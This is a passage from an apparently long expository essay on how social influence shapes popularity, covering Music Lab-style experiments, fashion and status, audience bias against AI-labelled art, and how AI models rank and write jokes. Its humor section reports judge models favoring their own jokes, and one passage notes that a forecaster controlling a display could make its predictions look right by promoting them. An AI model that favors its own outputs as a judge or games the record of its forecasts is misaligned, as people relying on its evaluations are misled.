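False approval may sway a crowd more than false disapproval. The review *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues gave more than 100,000 website comments a fake upvote, a fake downvote or neither. Fake upvotes attracted more real upvotes, while fake downvotes attracted both more real downvotes and more real upvotes, which roughly canceled out.

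### Crowds that correct themselves

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt thinks that people have read too much into these results. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that a crowd gets stuck on the worse of two options, A, only if

$$P(\text{next person chooses } A) \ge \text{share of earlier choices that went to } A$$

Suppose that 15% of people would choose A on their own, but 95% of the early arrivals happen to choose it. If the next people give equal weight to their own preference and to the crowd's, 55% of them choose A. Because this is a smaller majority, A's overall share drops, and later arrivals see less support for A. The share keeps falling until it reaches 15%.

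The same arithmetic applies to any fixed weight on the crowd below 100%, but A's majority lasts longer as that weight rises. With equal weights, A loses its majority, on average, once the total number of choices is about five times the number in the false start. If people gave the crowd nine tenths of the weight, the total would have to reach nearly 4,000 times that number, and a pop song may be forgotten long before then.

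Van de Rijt also reanalyzed the Music Lab data. In the inverted worlds, every better song that had swapped places with a worse one was gaining on it when the experiment ended. This is compatible with the 2008 conclusion, since a weak song can do much better than it deserves even as its lead shrinks. He then split the downloads in each of the original 16 worlds into earlier and later halves. In experiment 1, the rank correlation with quality rose in all eight worlds, from 0.57–0.69 to 0.73–0.81. Samples from the independent group scored only about 0.79 in the later half, so the worlds had little room left to improve. In experiment 2, the correlation rose in seven of the eight worlds, and the same song was the most popular in all seven.

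He accepts that influence made market shares more unequal and harder to predict. He disagrees about rankings, which he expects to follow quality in the long run, even when a slightly better song ends up with a far larger audience.

To study how crowds correct themselves, van de Rijt gave 5,068 people seven choices between two options, including wallpapers, pieces of modern art and song fragments. He gave the less popular option a false lead of about 93%. In all seven cases the lead disappeared and the other option won. But everyone saw both options, which is rarely true of songs or books. In another version, people saw only what two randomly selected predecessors had chosen, and if those two agreed, the computer made the same choice for them. The less popular option then won two of the seven contests, though neither was about art or music. Van de Rijt concludes that when bad options stay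 on top, it is usually because people never see the alternatives.

### The order of the list

In experiment 2, popular songs had both higher counts and better positions in the list, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Hogg and Lerman tried to separate them with their science stories. They estimate that a story at the top of the list got about five times as much attention as one in the middle, and that visible votes affected a story's popularity about half as much as its position or its content did. In earlier work, they found that ordering alone could explain much of the inequality and unpredictability that others had attributed to social influence.

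In the model of Krumme and colleagues, sorting by popularity can protect a lucky song because, once download counts are large, a song's relative growth depends on its visibility multiplied by its quality. Suppose half the people who try song A download it, but only 30% of those who try song B do. If B has reached the top by luck, and being there doubles its visibility, B scores 0.6 (2 × 0.3) against A's 0.5 and stays ahead. If the site instead puts A at the top, A has the advantage in both visibility and quality. Van Hentenryck and colleagues prove more generally in *Aligning Popularity and Quality in Online Cultural Markets* that if a site ranks products by quality, the market almost surely converges to a monopoly for the best one.

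Such a market is predictable, but a product that is only slightly better than its rivals ends up with all of it. Like the Bradley–Terry formula, the model gives each product a single quality for all listeners, so a song that only a minority loves could lose its whole audience.

Abeliuk and colleagues tested ranking by quality on 1,621 people, who each chose one of ten science stories to read and could then recommend it. They defined quality as the share of a story's readers who recommended it. When they showed counts and ranked by popularity, a different story won in each of four worlds, and the winner took half of all recommendations on average. When they showed counts but ranked by quality, two stories of similar quality shared the four wins, and unpredictability was significantly lower. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was still 0.52, compared with 0.57 under popularity ranking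 and 0.35 when the order was random and people saw no counts.

The experiment probably makes quality ranking look better than it is. The researchers estimated quality from all 16 worlds together, so every world with that ranking showed the same order at any given moment. This would have made the worlds more alike even if the estimates had been wrong. A real website has data from only one world, and those data already reflect its past rankings.

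### Worlds with different tastes

Epstein and colleagues repeated the Music Lab design with AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals, such as a cross between a hammerhead shark and a macaw. Across 16 worlds, 549 people voted for their favorites, and visible votes again made the results more unequal and less predictable. Participants also labeled the animals' features, so the researchers could compare which kinds of animals were popular in each world. In most worlds without visible votes, people favored animals with heads, eyes and noses, but in several worlds with visible votes, they came to favor eyeless, headless creatures that seemed to live underwater.

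The researchers recruited fewer people than planned, and one of their three measures of divergence between worlds showed no overall effect. Still, the result suggests that social influence can do more than reshuffle a chart. A crowd that begins with an odd favorite may go on to explore a whole style that people choosing alone would have passed over. Van de Rijt's framework would count that as an error waiting for correction, but for art it is less obvious that the independent choice is the right standard. (People may also want to differ from the crowd, which none of these models includes.)

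### The limits of forecasting a hit

Experts are bad at predicting hits, and Salganik and colleagues suspect that the reason isn't incompetence or a misreading of what people like. The eight worlds in their experiment had the same songs and indistinguishable groups of listeners, yet their results differed. A forecaster could not have predicted which result would occur in which world, even with unlimited further information about the songs or the listeners. The same applies to an AI, however well it models the music and the listeners.

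If an AI must forecast a song's share with a single number before release, its average error cannot be lower than half the song's unpredictability. For the song with shares of 10%, 4% and 1%, the best forecast is 4%, which is wrong by 6, 0 and 3 points. The average error is 3 points, half the song's unpredictability of 6 points. In experiment 2, the minimum average error was about 0.64 points per song, or roughly 30% of the average song's share. Part of this is sampling noise, which would shrink in a larger market. In the independent condition, the minimum was only 0.2 points.

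An AI can still forecast some things well. It could say that a song from the top of the independent ranking is unlikely to flop, or give probabilities for a range of outcomes. It could also wait until the crowd has begun to respond. In most of Abeliuk and colleagues' worlds with visible counts, the distribution of recommendations after the first 10% already correlated strongly with the final one. But a forecast based on these early responses uses information that didn't exist when the story was released.

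One hit or flop is therefore poor evidence of a forecaster's skill. An AI that ranked "Lockdown" 26th would have matched the song's independent ranking but looked wrong in the world where it came first, while an AI that predicted a number one for no good reason would have looked right there. A company that also controls the display could improve its record by putting its predicted hits at the top of the list. The 2008 experiment suggests that some of its bad predictions would then come true, at least for a while, and that people would download fewer songs.

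## Fashion, status and the identity of the maker

The download counts in Music Lab were anonymous, so participants couldn't tell whether a song's fans were classmates, parents or music critics. Outside the experiment, people usually know something about who likes what, and popularity can attract or repel them depending on who the fans are. For example, a teenager may start using a catchphrase because her friends use it, then stop because her father has started using it too.

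### Joining a crowd and leaving it

The sociologist Georg Simmel (1904), in *Fashion*, explains fashion by two needs, to belong to a group and to stand apart from other people. Wearing the current style meets both, since it unites the people who wear it and excludes everyone else. He argued that the upper classes take up a style, the lower classes copy it, and the upper classes then abandon it for a new one. He expected this cycle to run faster as people grew richer, because more of them could afford to copy the style. He also thought the content of a fashion was close to arbitrary, with no practical reason for trousers to be wide rather than narrow. If he was right, a designer (human or AI) can't learn what will be fashionable by studying clothes alone, and also has to know who is wearing them.

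The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979) that taste marks class even when nobody is trying to show off. In his surveys, working-class people tended to prefer pieces such as the *Blue Danube* waltz, while teachers and artists more often chose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*. People pick up such preferences at home and at school, and experience them as what they like. This is a problem for Hume's theory of true judges, because practice in an art and experience in comparing works take time and money. A panel of qualified critics may therefore all come from one class.

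Economists have names for the two sides of this. In 1950 Harvey Leibenstein called the extra demand for a product that arises because other people are consuming it the bandwagon effect, and the demand lost for the same reason the snob effect. Gisser, McClure and colleagues (2009), in *Some Anomalies Arising from Bandwagons that Impart Upward Sloping Segments*, write the bandwagon effect as a simple equation. Suppose $n$ identical people would each buy an amount $f(p)$ at price $p$ if they ignored one another, and each buys $c$ more for every unit that someone else buys. Each person's purchases $q$ then satisfy

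$$q = f(p) + c(n-1)\,q, \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{f(p)}{1-b} \quad\text{with}\quad b = c(n-1)$$

If $b$ is 0.5, people buy twice as much as they would on their own, and if it is 0.9, ten times as much. A negative $b$ gives a snob effect, so at −0.5 they buy only two thirds as much. Forecasts are sensitive to $b$. Someone who knew exactly how much people liked a coat on its own merits, but estimated $b$ at 0.8 when it was 0.9, would predict half the actual sales.

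If $b$ is above 1, the equation gives a negative number of purchases, which is impossible. Leibenstein thought bandwagons could never be that strong, because people run out of money. In 1991 the economist Gary Becker proposed that bandwagons could be strong enough for demand to rise with price over some range, but Gisser and colleagues found no evidence that this has ever happened. In the one estimate they know of, for vanity license plates, sales fell as prices rose. Leibenstein's argument is less convincing for jokes and catchphrases, which cost nothing to repeat.

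People may follow a crowd because they take popularity as a sign of quality. *Why is the Pack Persuasive?* (Lynn, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) tested this by having people choose a teammate for a word game. Some participants saw that 85% of earlier players had wanted one candidate and 50% the other. Popularity made candidates seem better even when participants could also see how well each had played. In a second experiment, this advantage disappeared once participants had chosen a teammate and were rating that person's performance. The study was about teammates, not songs, but its result fits the view that download counts in Music Lab mostly affected what people tried and not how much they liked it. Lynn and colleagues also cite research by Kovács and Sharkey in which a book's reviews got worse as it became more popular.

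### When the wrong group adopts a taste

The equation treats all other buyers alike, and Simmel's theory ranks them only by class. Neither explains why so many fashions start among poor and marginalized people, or why teenagers drop slang that their parents adopt, even though parents usually have higher status. Berger and Heath (2008) propose in *Who Drives Divergence?* that people use their tastes to signal what they are like. A heavy metal T-shirt, for example, helps metal fans find one another. If fashionable people with no interest in the music start wearing it, fans can no longer use it to recognize each other, and they may stop wearing it even if they don't dislike the newcomers. Their theory predicts that people will abandon a taste most readily when the adopters are unlike them, and when the taste is one that others use to judge them.

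To test the theory, the researchers' assistants sold yellow Livestrong wristbands for a cancer charity door to door in a Stanford dormitory, where 38 students bought one. A week later they sold 36 more in the dormitory next door, whose residents took part in extra academic activities and had a reputation as geeks. Students in the first dormitory rated these neighbors as unlike themselves, though they didn't dislike them. In the week after the neighbors got their wristbands, the number of people wearing one in the first dormitory fell by 32%. It fell by only 6% in a dormitory across campus, where students had bought theirs on the same evening as the first dormitory but were less likely to see the geeks wearing them.

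Boredom can't easily explain the difference, since both groups had owned the wristbands for the same length of time. But the comparison involved only 36 students and barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.05). Berger and Heath also concede that students may have reacted to seeing more wristbands, regardless of who wore them.

In another of their experiments, 76 undergraduates read newspaper articles and then picked snacks in a mock shop. For some of them, one article said that graduate students ate the most junk food on campus. In other versions, the article said that undergraduates ate the most, or had nothing to do with food. Those who had read about graduate students chose less junk food when other people could see their choices, but the article made no detectable difference when they chose in private. Ratings collected in private could therefore stay as high as ever while people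 give something up in public.

The other experiments mostly asked people what they would do. Thirty-four students imagined that a catchphrase used only by them and their friends had spread to each of 15 other groups. In 14 of the cases, they said on average that they would use it less. They were more willing to drop it if they disliked the group or found it dissimilar, but contrary to Simmel, the group's status made no clear difference. Another 132 students said what share of a group would have to copy one of their preferences before they gave it up. On average, they said they would give up a hairstyle if 54% of business executives or 71% of Princeton students copied it. They would keep their brand of dish soap even if everyone in the other group switched to it.

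People may misjudge how they would behave, and most of the participants were Stanford students. Still, the pattern is a reason to distrust the number of people who adopt a style as a measure of success in fashion or slang, because new admirers can drive away some of the existing ones.

### Early prestige in artists' careers

In the art market, a few institutions' approval counts for far more than most people's. Fraiberger, Sinatra and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying reputation and success in art*, reconstructed the exhibition histories of 496,354 artists between 1980 and 2016. They linked two galleries or museums whenever an artist had shown at one and later at the other. An institution got a high prestige score if it had strong links to other high-scoring institutions, a measure called eigenvector centrality. The scores agreed well with grades that a team of experts had given many of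 the institutions, and with the prices of the work they showed.

The researchers then grouped artists by the average prestige of their first five exhibitions. Ten years after their fifth exhibition, 39% of those who had started in the top 20% of institutions were still exhibiting, compared with 14% of those who had started in the bottom 40%. Among artists with longer careers, 58.6% of those who started at the top stayed there, and only 0.2% ended up at the bottom. Of those who started at the bottom, 240 people, or about 10%, reached the top. They had typically shown at a wider range of venues early on, and they broke through within ten years.

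To see what could produce this pattern, Fraiberger and colleagues simulated the careers. When an artist's next venue depended only on the current one, the simulation moved everyone toward institutions of middling prestige. It matched real careers much better when the next venue also depended on the average prestige of the artist's past shows, up to about the last 12. So a good show at a minor gallery leads to different invitations depending on where the artist has exhibited before.

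The start of an artist's career predicts the rest of it, but ArtsJournal's *identification please* (2018) objects that the data can't show why some artists had early success. Prestigious museums may be good at spotting talent, or they may make ordinary artists famous, and both would produce the same numbers. Fraiberger and colleagues have some evidence that access matters. Artists' chances of starting at the top vary greatly by country of birth, and the researchers see no reason to expect talent to vary in the same way. But training and money also differ between countries and may affect the work itself. Separating these explanations would require something like Music Lab's parallel worlds, with the same artist starting at a famous museum in one and a small-town gallery in another. Fraiberger and colleagues suggest lotteries for places at prestigious venues to make the art world fairer, and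 these would also come close to such an experiment.

### Songs slightly unlike their rivals

Pop songs show a milder version of the tension between fitting in and standing out. Eleven features of a song, such as danceability and energy, can be compared with those of songs that charted during the previous year, with more weight on songs of the same genre. For 25,102 songs that reached Billboard's Hot 100, the average similarity was 0.81, where 1 means identical, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Songs that sounded somewhat less typical tended to climb higher and stay on the chart longer, but the most unusual ones did worse. The Beatles' "Come Together", which reached number one in 1969, scored 0.66, over two standard deviations below that year's average.

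The advantage is modest. A song one standard deviation less typical than average stayed on the chart for about 11.5 weeks, compared with 11 for the average song. The data leave out songs that never charted, so they can't show how unusual a song can be before hardly anyone listens to it.

Even so, it would be hard to use the finding to produce hits. How unusual a song sounds depends on what everyone else releases at the same time, and if they all copy last year's slightly odd hit, that style no longer sounds odd. A model that predicts approval from the song alone would not account for what else is being released.

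### The same work under a different label

Audiences also care about who or what made a work. Studies of AI art often compare pictures by people with different pictures by AI. *Know Your Author*, a 2026 paper on short fiction, warns that lower ratings in such studies may reflect the pictures themselves rather than beliefs about who made them. The cleaner test shows everyone the same work and changes only the label. The paper uses AI-written stories with randomly assigned labels.

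De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled experiments on how people respond to visual art when they believe that AI made it. This belief lowered their ratings. The drop was moderate for judgments about meaning, which include how creative or skillful a work seems (26 studies). It was small for liking, beauty and emotion (27 studies) and for basic visual qualities such as color and brightness (six studies). By convention, "small" means about a fifth of a standard deviation and "moderate" about half.

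Experiments on how consumers more generally respond to AI labels give a similar average effect of −0.21 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.14. But the results vary so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from −1.20 to +0.78. If the true effects follow a bell curve with that average and spread, the label does no harm or helps in about a third of settings.

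Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, reports that in de Rooij's data younger people showed a much weaker bias against AI art, and that evidence of the bias was stronger in online experiments than in those in laboratories and galleries. In some settings the penalty nearly vanished. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper on suspicion in online book reviews, describes research in which people trusted AI-written content less only where they believed it was mixed with human writing. Amazon's bookshop mixes the two, and readers there can suspect any book without being able to check.

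Earlier experiments suggest why the label matters. In four experiments with 1,708 people, *Defending humankind* found that people thought the same artwork was less creative when they believed AI had made it, and therefore felt less awe. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, the penalty persisted even when the label described AI as only helping a human artist.

How much people like a picture may also affect whether they think AI made it. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who love an AI-generated picture tend to think a human made it. Someone who dislikes a picture may likewise decide that AI made it. A survey that finds low ratings among people who suspect AI therefore doesn't show whether the suspicion caused the dislike or resulted from it.

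### Rules for charts, prizes and exhibitions

Some institutions have rules on whether AI-generated work qualifies for recognition. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, an AI-generated act, topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart, which ranks songs by paid downloads. Two months later, the Swedish recording industry's trade body kept a streaming hit by Jacub, an AI-generated singer, off the country's official chart because its rules exclude songs that are mainly AI-generated. Under those rules, neither popularity nor quality could earn the song a place on the chart.

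Prizes have set different rules on AI use. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, announced in April 2025 that using generative AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances of a nomination. It added that voters should consider how central a human was to the creative authorship. In December 2025 the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association said that authors who had used language models for part of a work could compete for its Nebula Awards if they disclosed this. It barred such works after an outcry from writers.

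Sellers and exhibitors of visual art disagree as well. Christie's held an auction devoted to AI art in early 2025, although thousands of people had signed a letter asking the auction house to cancel it. San Diego Comic-Con banned AI work from its art show in January 2026. Any rule that depends on how much a human contributed needs evidence from outside the work, because nobody can reliably judge that contribution by looking or listening.

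### Prejudice or part of the judgment

The label penalty is arguably a prejudice that a fair test should remove, because people rate the visual qualities of the same picture lower when they believe AI made it, although that belief can't change qualities such as its brightness. De Rooij compares the reaction to early worries about photography, which is now an established art, and thinks that resistance to AI may also pass. In Scientific American, a researcher describes three experiments, with 100 participants each, and concludes that people have no instinctive moral objection to AI art but learn to object over time. People can learn to object for good reasons, but this finding does suggest that an audience's current reaction is a poor guide to its later one.

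On the other reading, the maker is a legitimate part of what people are judging. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, observe that people treat a work as evidence of the circumstances in which someone made it. *The Man with the Golden Helmet* was Berlin's most famous painting for decades, while people believed it was by Rembrandt. Fraiberger and colleagues recount that it lost much of its artistic and economic value after evidence emerged in the 1980s that he hadn't painted it. Some of that loss was surely due to snobbery, but viewers had also admired the painting as something Rembrandt did, and they were mistaken about that. To take a simpler case, a comedian's joke about her own divorce may depend on her having had one, and an AI telling it in the first person would be making it up.

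This second reading can go too far. Hullman and colleagues point out that audiences have valued epic poems without needing an author for them. They also warn that critics who assume AI work lacks what they are looking for will learn nothing by examining it.

De Rooij's results partly support both readings. The penalty for the AI label is largest when viewers judge how much skill or creativity went into a picture. They are then partly judging its maker, so the label is relevant. The penalty for color and brightness is smaller but much harder to defend. Whether the label should affect judgments of liking and beauty is disputed. Many of the experiments also presented AI as an independent artist, whereas artists mostly use it as a tool. Viewers may have been responding to that misleading description, so the experiments probably exaggerate the defensible part of the penalty.

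### What a blind test can measure

If the penalty for AI work comes from prejudice, one remedy is to hide who made it, as orchestras have done by holding auditions behind a screen. Coxon knew that the humor in the chat channel came from Claude, so his colleagues could fairly have asked him to judge it again, unlabeled and mixed in with jokes by people. People can still guess the source when it is hidden, and *Beauty Is Human* advises researchers to expect ratings and guesses to be linked, whichever they ask for first. To find out how beliefs about the source affect ratings, researchers have to control those beliefs, for example by assigning "human", "AI" or no label at random. Without the unlabeled group, they couldn't tell whether a gap between the other two came from the AI label lowering ratings or the human label raising them.

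If the maker is part of what people are judging, a blind test can still show whether a joke works on the page or a picture pleases the eye, but not whether people will value the work once they know where it came from. To test that, the judges need a true account of how it was made. On this view, Coxon was entitled to take Claude's authorship into account, and a blind retest would have answered a narrower question than the one he was asking.

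*Beauty Is Human* cites evidence that people who first judge a work blind lower their ratings when they learn it was made by AI. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require labels on some AI-generated content, so audiences will often have this information. A company that collects only blind ratings may therefore overestimate how well its labeled work will do. It could check by showing the same work to a second group, with the label it will carry and in the setting where people will see it, since ratings may fall more online than in a gallery.

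## What humor tests measure

*The New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest has what a blind test of Claude's jokes would have needed, a supply of human jokes and a crowd of judges. Each week the magazine publishes a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in suggestions, often thousands. Editors choose three finalists, and readers vote for the winner. For many contests, readers have also rated the other entries online as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. Researchers can therefore compare an AI's choices with the editors' and readers' judgments of the same captions.

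### Three tasks from one contest

*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) turned 14 years of cartoon caption contests into three tasks. In matching, a model has to pick which of five captions was written for a given cartoon. The other four were finalists in other weeks, so they are good jokes that were written for different cartoons. In ranking, the model has to pick which of two captions for the same cartoon the editors or the crowd preferred. In explanation, it has to explain why a caption is funny.

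One of the cartoons shows people at a meeting drinking from gigantic coffee mugs. The winning caption was "Can you please pass the cow?", and a losing one was "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous." Both fit the picture, so a model can't rank them just by working out what it shows.

In the early results, people did better than models. The best model that worked from the images got 62% of the matching questions right, while three people averaged 94%. GPT-4, tested in 2023, got 84.5%, but it worked from human-written descriptions of the cartoons. It picked the crowd's favorite in 73% of pairs, while the three people did so in 84%. Judges preferred a human explanation to GPT-4's more than two thirds of the time. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 study with 250 million caption ratings still found systematic differences between the rankings made by language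 models and those made by people.

The three people picked the editors' finalist in only 64.6% of pairs, while a version of GPT-3 trained on the contest picked it in 69.8%. A model given only the captions, without the cartoon or a description of it, picked it in 64.5%. Finalists must differ from other captions in their wording, and a model can score as well as a person by using those differences.

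### Training a model to pick the favorite

A team at Koç University has since trained models for these tasks, working with Bob Mankoff, a former cartoon editor of *The New Yorker*. Their paper, *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026), starts from the theory that a joke presents something that doesn't fit and then makes sense of it in an unexpected way. In one example, a giant amoeba sits in an airplane seat. The correct caption, "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats," makes sense of the amoeba by applying the airline's rules to it.

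The team trained each of three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available model that can process images, in three stages. In the first, the model continued its general training on texts about captions, such as podcast transcripts and caption-writing guides. In the second, it learned to imitate worked analyses of cartoons. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written these analyses using a template based on how expert captionists work. Each analysis described the scene, identified what was odd about it, and checked which caption resolved the oddity.

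The third stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several analyses of each question, each ending in a choice of caption. The reward was

$$R = \lambda_a R_a + \lambda_f R_f + \mathbb{1}[R_a = 1]\,(\lambda_p R_p + \lambda_s R_s)$$

Here $R_a$ is 1 if the model chose the right caption, which in the ranking task means the crowd's favorite. $R_f$ rewards the correct format. A judge model supplies the other two terms. $R_p$ is higher if the analysis mentions the important things in the picture, and $R_s$ is higher if it meets guidelines on things like wordplay and phrasing. The $\lambda$s are weights. The bracket counts only when the choice is right, so a good analysis can't make up for a wrong answer.

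Vural and colleagues presented their results in October 2026 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They added two harder ranking tasks, which use captions whose rank in the crowd's ratings is known. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the largest model, OpenAI's o3, and people.

| | Matching | Ranking | Top 10 vs. about 1,000th | 30s vs. 300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
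| 21 non-experts | 53.0 | 65.6 | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| One expert captionist | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| o3 | 83.3 | 62.9 | 69.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen before training | 56.0 | 55.6 | 53.7 | 50.3 |
| Qwen after training | 69.3 | 76.1 | 62.6 | 50.9 |

The trained model beat both the non-experts and o3 by more than ten points on the ordinary ranking task, but it did no better than guessing on the hardest pairs. That may be partly because the crowd's ratings can't reliably separate the 35th-best caption from the 305th. The average contest in Hessel and colleagues' data has 6,100 captions and 445,000 ratings, or about 73 ratings per caption.

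Whether the model outperforms people also depends on which people it is compared with. Vural and colleagues' non-experts scored 53% on matching, while the three people in the earlier study, two of whom co-wrote it, scored 94%. Those three also picked the crowd's favorite 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the new model, though the pairs may not be the same. The expert's perfect scores are hard to interpret too, because someone with long experience of the contest may remember the finalists.

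Vural and colleagues describe the worked analyses as the main source of improvement, but I don't think their figures for the smallest model support this. The analyses alone raised its ranking score from 55.1% to 56.9%, while reinforcement learning alone raised it to 59.0%. The gap was much wider on matching, where the analyses raised the score from 42.7% to 47.0% and reinforcement learning raised it to 56.7%. All three stages together reached 64.4% on ranking, so they do seem to work better together. The judge model's two terms also mattered, since the three stages reached only 58.0% without them.

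### How a model can out-predict the crowd's members

The Koç model beat the non-experts the same way the emotion model beat 87% of its annotators. The non-experts chose the captions they preferred, but the test scored them on whether they matched the group's preference. Suppose 65% of readers prefer caption A to caption B. A randomly chosen reader has a 65% chance of agreeing with the majority, and the 35% who prefer B haven't misjudged anything. A model that has learned which kind of caption usually wins can pick A every time.

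If $p_i$ is the share of people who prefer the more popular caption in pair $i$, a typical person's expected score is the average of the $p_i$, while a perfect predictor of the majority scores 100%. The non-experts' 65.6% is about what we would expect if, on average, two thirds of people preferred the more popular caption. For this reason, Hessel and colleagues warn that human scores on their ranking task are not an upper limit for models.

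### Picking jokes and writing them

A model that ranks captions well could select captions in best-of-N sampling, but its ranking ability shows only that it can choose between jokes somebody else wrote. Vural and colleagues say their models can also write plausible captions, but support this with examples rather than a blind test.

There is some direct evidence that a model that judges humor well may not produce it well. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had judge models compare jokes by nine AI systems, two at a time, and turned the results into Bradley–Terry scores. Their main judge, Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, ranked its own jokes eighth out of nine. Written reasoning also seems to affect the two tasks differently. It was part of the training that made the Koç models better at choosing captions, but in *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) found that models trained to reason before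 telling a joke tended to explain it, and usually ranked lower than models that told it without reasoning first.

AI joke writing has improved since 2023, when researchers collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT and found that 90% of them repeated the same 25. Newer systems break the work into steps. In *On the Wings of Imagination*, Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a system that looks for a conflict in a cartoon, follows chains of association from it, and then writes a caption. For the cartoon with the gigantic mugs, it moved from coffee to milk to cow and produced "HR says we can expense a cow now." They report an average improvement of about 7% over other AI methods in automatic and human evaluations. The cow caption is good, but it is very close to the published winner, which a language model could have seen in training.

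Comparisons with human writers give a mixed picture. In a 2024 study by Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz, raters found ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as those of ordinary people, and its satirical headlines about as funny as ones from *The Onion*. The same year, Piotr Mirowski and colleagues reported that professional comedians who had tried writing with language models mostly found the results bland. Both can be true. Beating an amateur at a single joke is a much lower bar than giving a comedian something she would want to perform. (Both studies used models that are now very old.)

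Human jokes are not necessarily better training material. When Ajayi and Mitra trained their joke-writing model further on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli, its rating fell from 1,084 to 653. They suggest that his jokes depend on live delivery. But the rating came from a judge model reading text, so the experiment can't show how a live audience would have responded to the jokes.

### Three raters and sixty pairs

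Ajayi and Mitra checked their judge model against people by asking three raters to choose the funnier joke in each of 60 pairs of AI-written jokes. The raters were graduate students in computing, chosen from 12 candidates partly because they agreed with others on a trial set. Even so, all three chose the same joke in only 31.7% of pairs. Raters choosing at random would all agree 25% of the time on average, and over 60 pairs they would reach at least 31.7% about one time in seven.

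Low agreement limits the score that any judge can get. In the 68.3% of pairs where the raters split two to one, a judge can match at most two of the three votes. Even a judge that had seen all the votes could therefore match no more than

$$0.317 + 0.683 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 77\%$$

of them. A judge that hasn't seen the votes faces a lower limit. Suppose that in every pair, 65% of people in general would prefer one of the jokes. Three people chosen at random would then be unanimous about 32% of the time, just as these raters were. A judge that always knew the more popular joke would match 65% of individual votes. It would match only 72% of the three-person majorities, because a group of three often has an untypical majority. With 25 raters per pair, it would match about 94%.

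A score of 70% on such a test could be close to perfect, and a developer who pushed a model beyond 72% would probably be fitting it to the individual tastes of three students. More raters would make the majority's preference clearer, though 35% of the audience would still prefer the other joke.

The judge model matched the raters' majority in 35 of 60 pairs (58.3%) and agreed with 52.4% of individual votes. Random guessing would match the majority in at least 35 pairs about one time in eight, though Ajayi and Mitra call the 58.3% result well above chance.

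### Whether judge models share a sense of humor

If judge models agreed with one another much more than people do, they might have found something real about humor that individual people are too idiosyncratic to see, or they might share a bias. The best evidence comes from *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest of several cards, many of them rude. Fettach and colleagues took 4,947 rounds from an online version, in which a player chooses from ten cards, and had Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 make the same choices.

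The models matched the player's choice between 13% and 18% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Two models made the same choice 21% to 45% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers ran the models between January and March 2026, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the figures may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

The low match with players doesn't by itself show that the models judge humor badly, because each round records one person's choice, and nobody knows how often a second person would have made the same one. The models may also have been following the crowd's taste, which would make them agree with one another more than with any individual. But they did worse than a simple rule that ignored the sentence and picked the card that had won most often in other games. That rule was right 19% of the time, and models that knew the crowd's taste well should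 have at least equaled it.

The models shared some preferences about subject matter. Four of the five chose cards about bodily functions in 31% to 40% of rounds, compared with 21% for the human players, and all five chose fewer cards about politics or identity than the players did. Fettach and colleagues suggest that safety training may steer models away from politics and identity. The instructions may also have mattered, since they allowed profanity.

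The models also favored certain positions in the list. DeepSeek, for example, chose the third card unusually often. This is a bias, because moving a card doesn't change the joke. It can't explain why the models agreed with one another, however, because Fettach and colleagues compared choices that two models had made from differently shuffled lists. A preference for bodily humor is harder to dismiss as bias, since many people have it and we would call it taste in a person. But a developer who uses a model to stand in for an audience needs it to match that audience's taste, and will get systematic errors if the model consistently favors something else.

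Agreement between the judges in *HumorRank* has similar limits. Llama and a second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, chose the same winner in 82.9% of 25,200 comparisons and ranked the nine systems in nearly the same order. Ajayi and Mitra had first tried asking for scores on four aspects of each joke, but 88.5% of the jokes came out at exactly 70 out of 100. They had also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, and each chose its own joke in 87.5% of its comparisons. For GPT-5 this is weak evidence of bias, since Llama also preferred GPT-5's jokes 84% of the time. But Gemini's jokes won only 63% of comparisons when Llama judged similar headlines, so Gemini was probably favoring itself.

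Three people then judged 90 of the pairs. Ajayi and Mitra measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is meant to be 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The three people scored 0.42 among themselves and 0.43 with Llama added, which suggests that Llama agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. But these scores may reflect no more than chance agreement, because the researchers recorded each vote as the name of the winning system. If the nine names came up about equally often, the formula would put chance agreement at one in nine. Two people tossing coins over the same pair would agree half the time, so they would score 0.44. Similarly, *HumorGen* reports an alpha of 0.41 for the raters and judge together on its 60 pairs, but its reported rates of agreement imply only about 0.07 if each vote is counted simply as being for the first or second joke.

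The judges also had ties to one of the models they ranked. HumorGen-7B, the small model that Ajayi and Mitra trained to write jokes, beat the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on three of the four leaderboards. It was trained on jokes that Llama, one of the judges, had picked as the best of 24 for each prompt. The second judge comes from the Qwen family, as do HumorGen-7B and one of the two models that wrote its training jokes. People might also prefer its jokes to Gemini's, but the human raters compared the two on only five pairs.

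## Whose judgment counts in art, design and fiction

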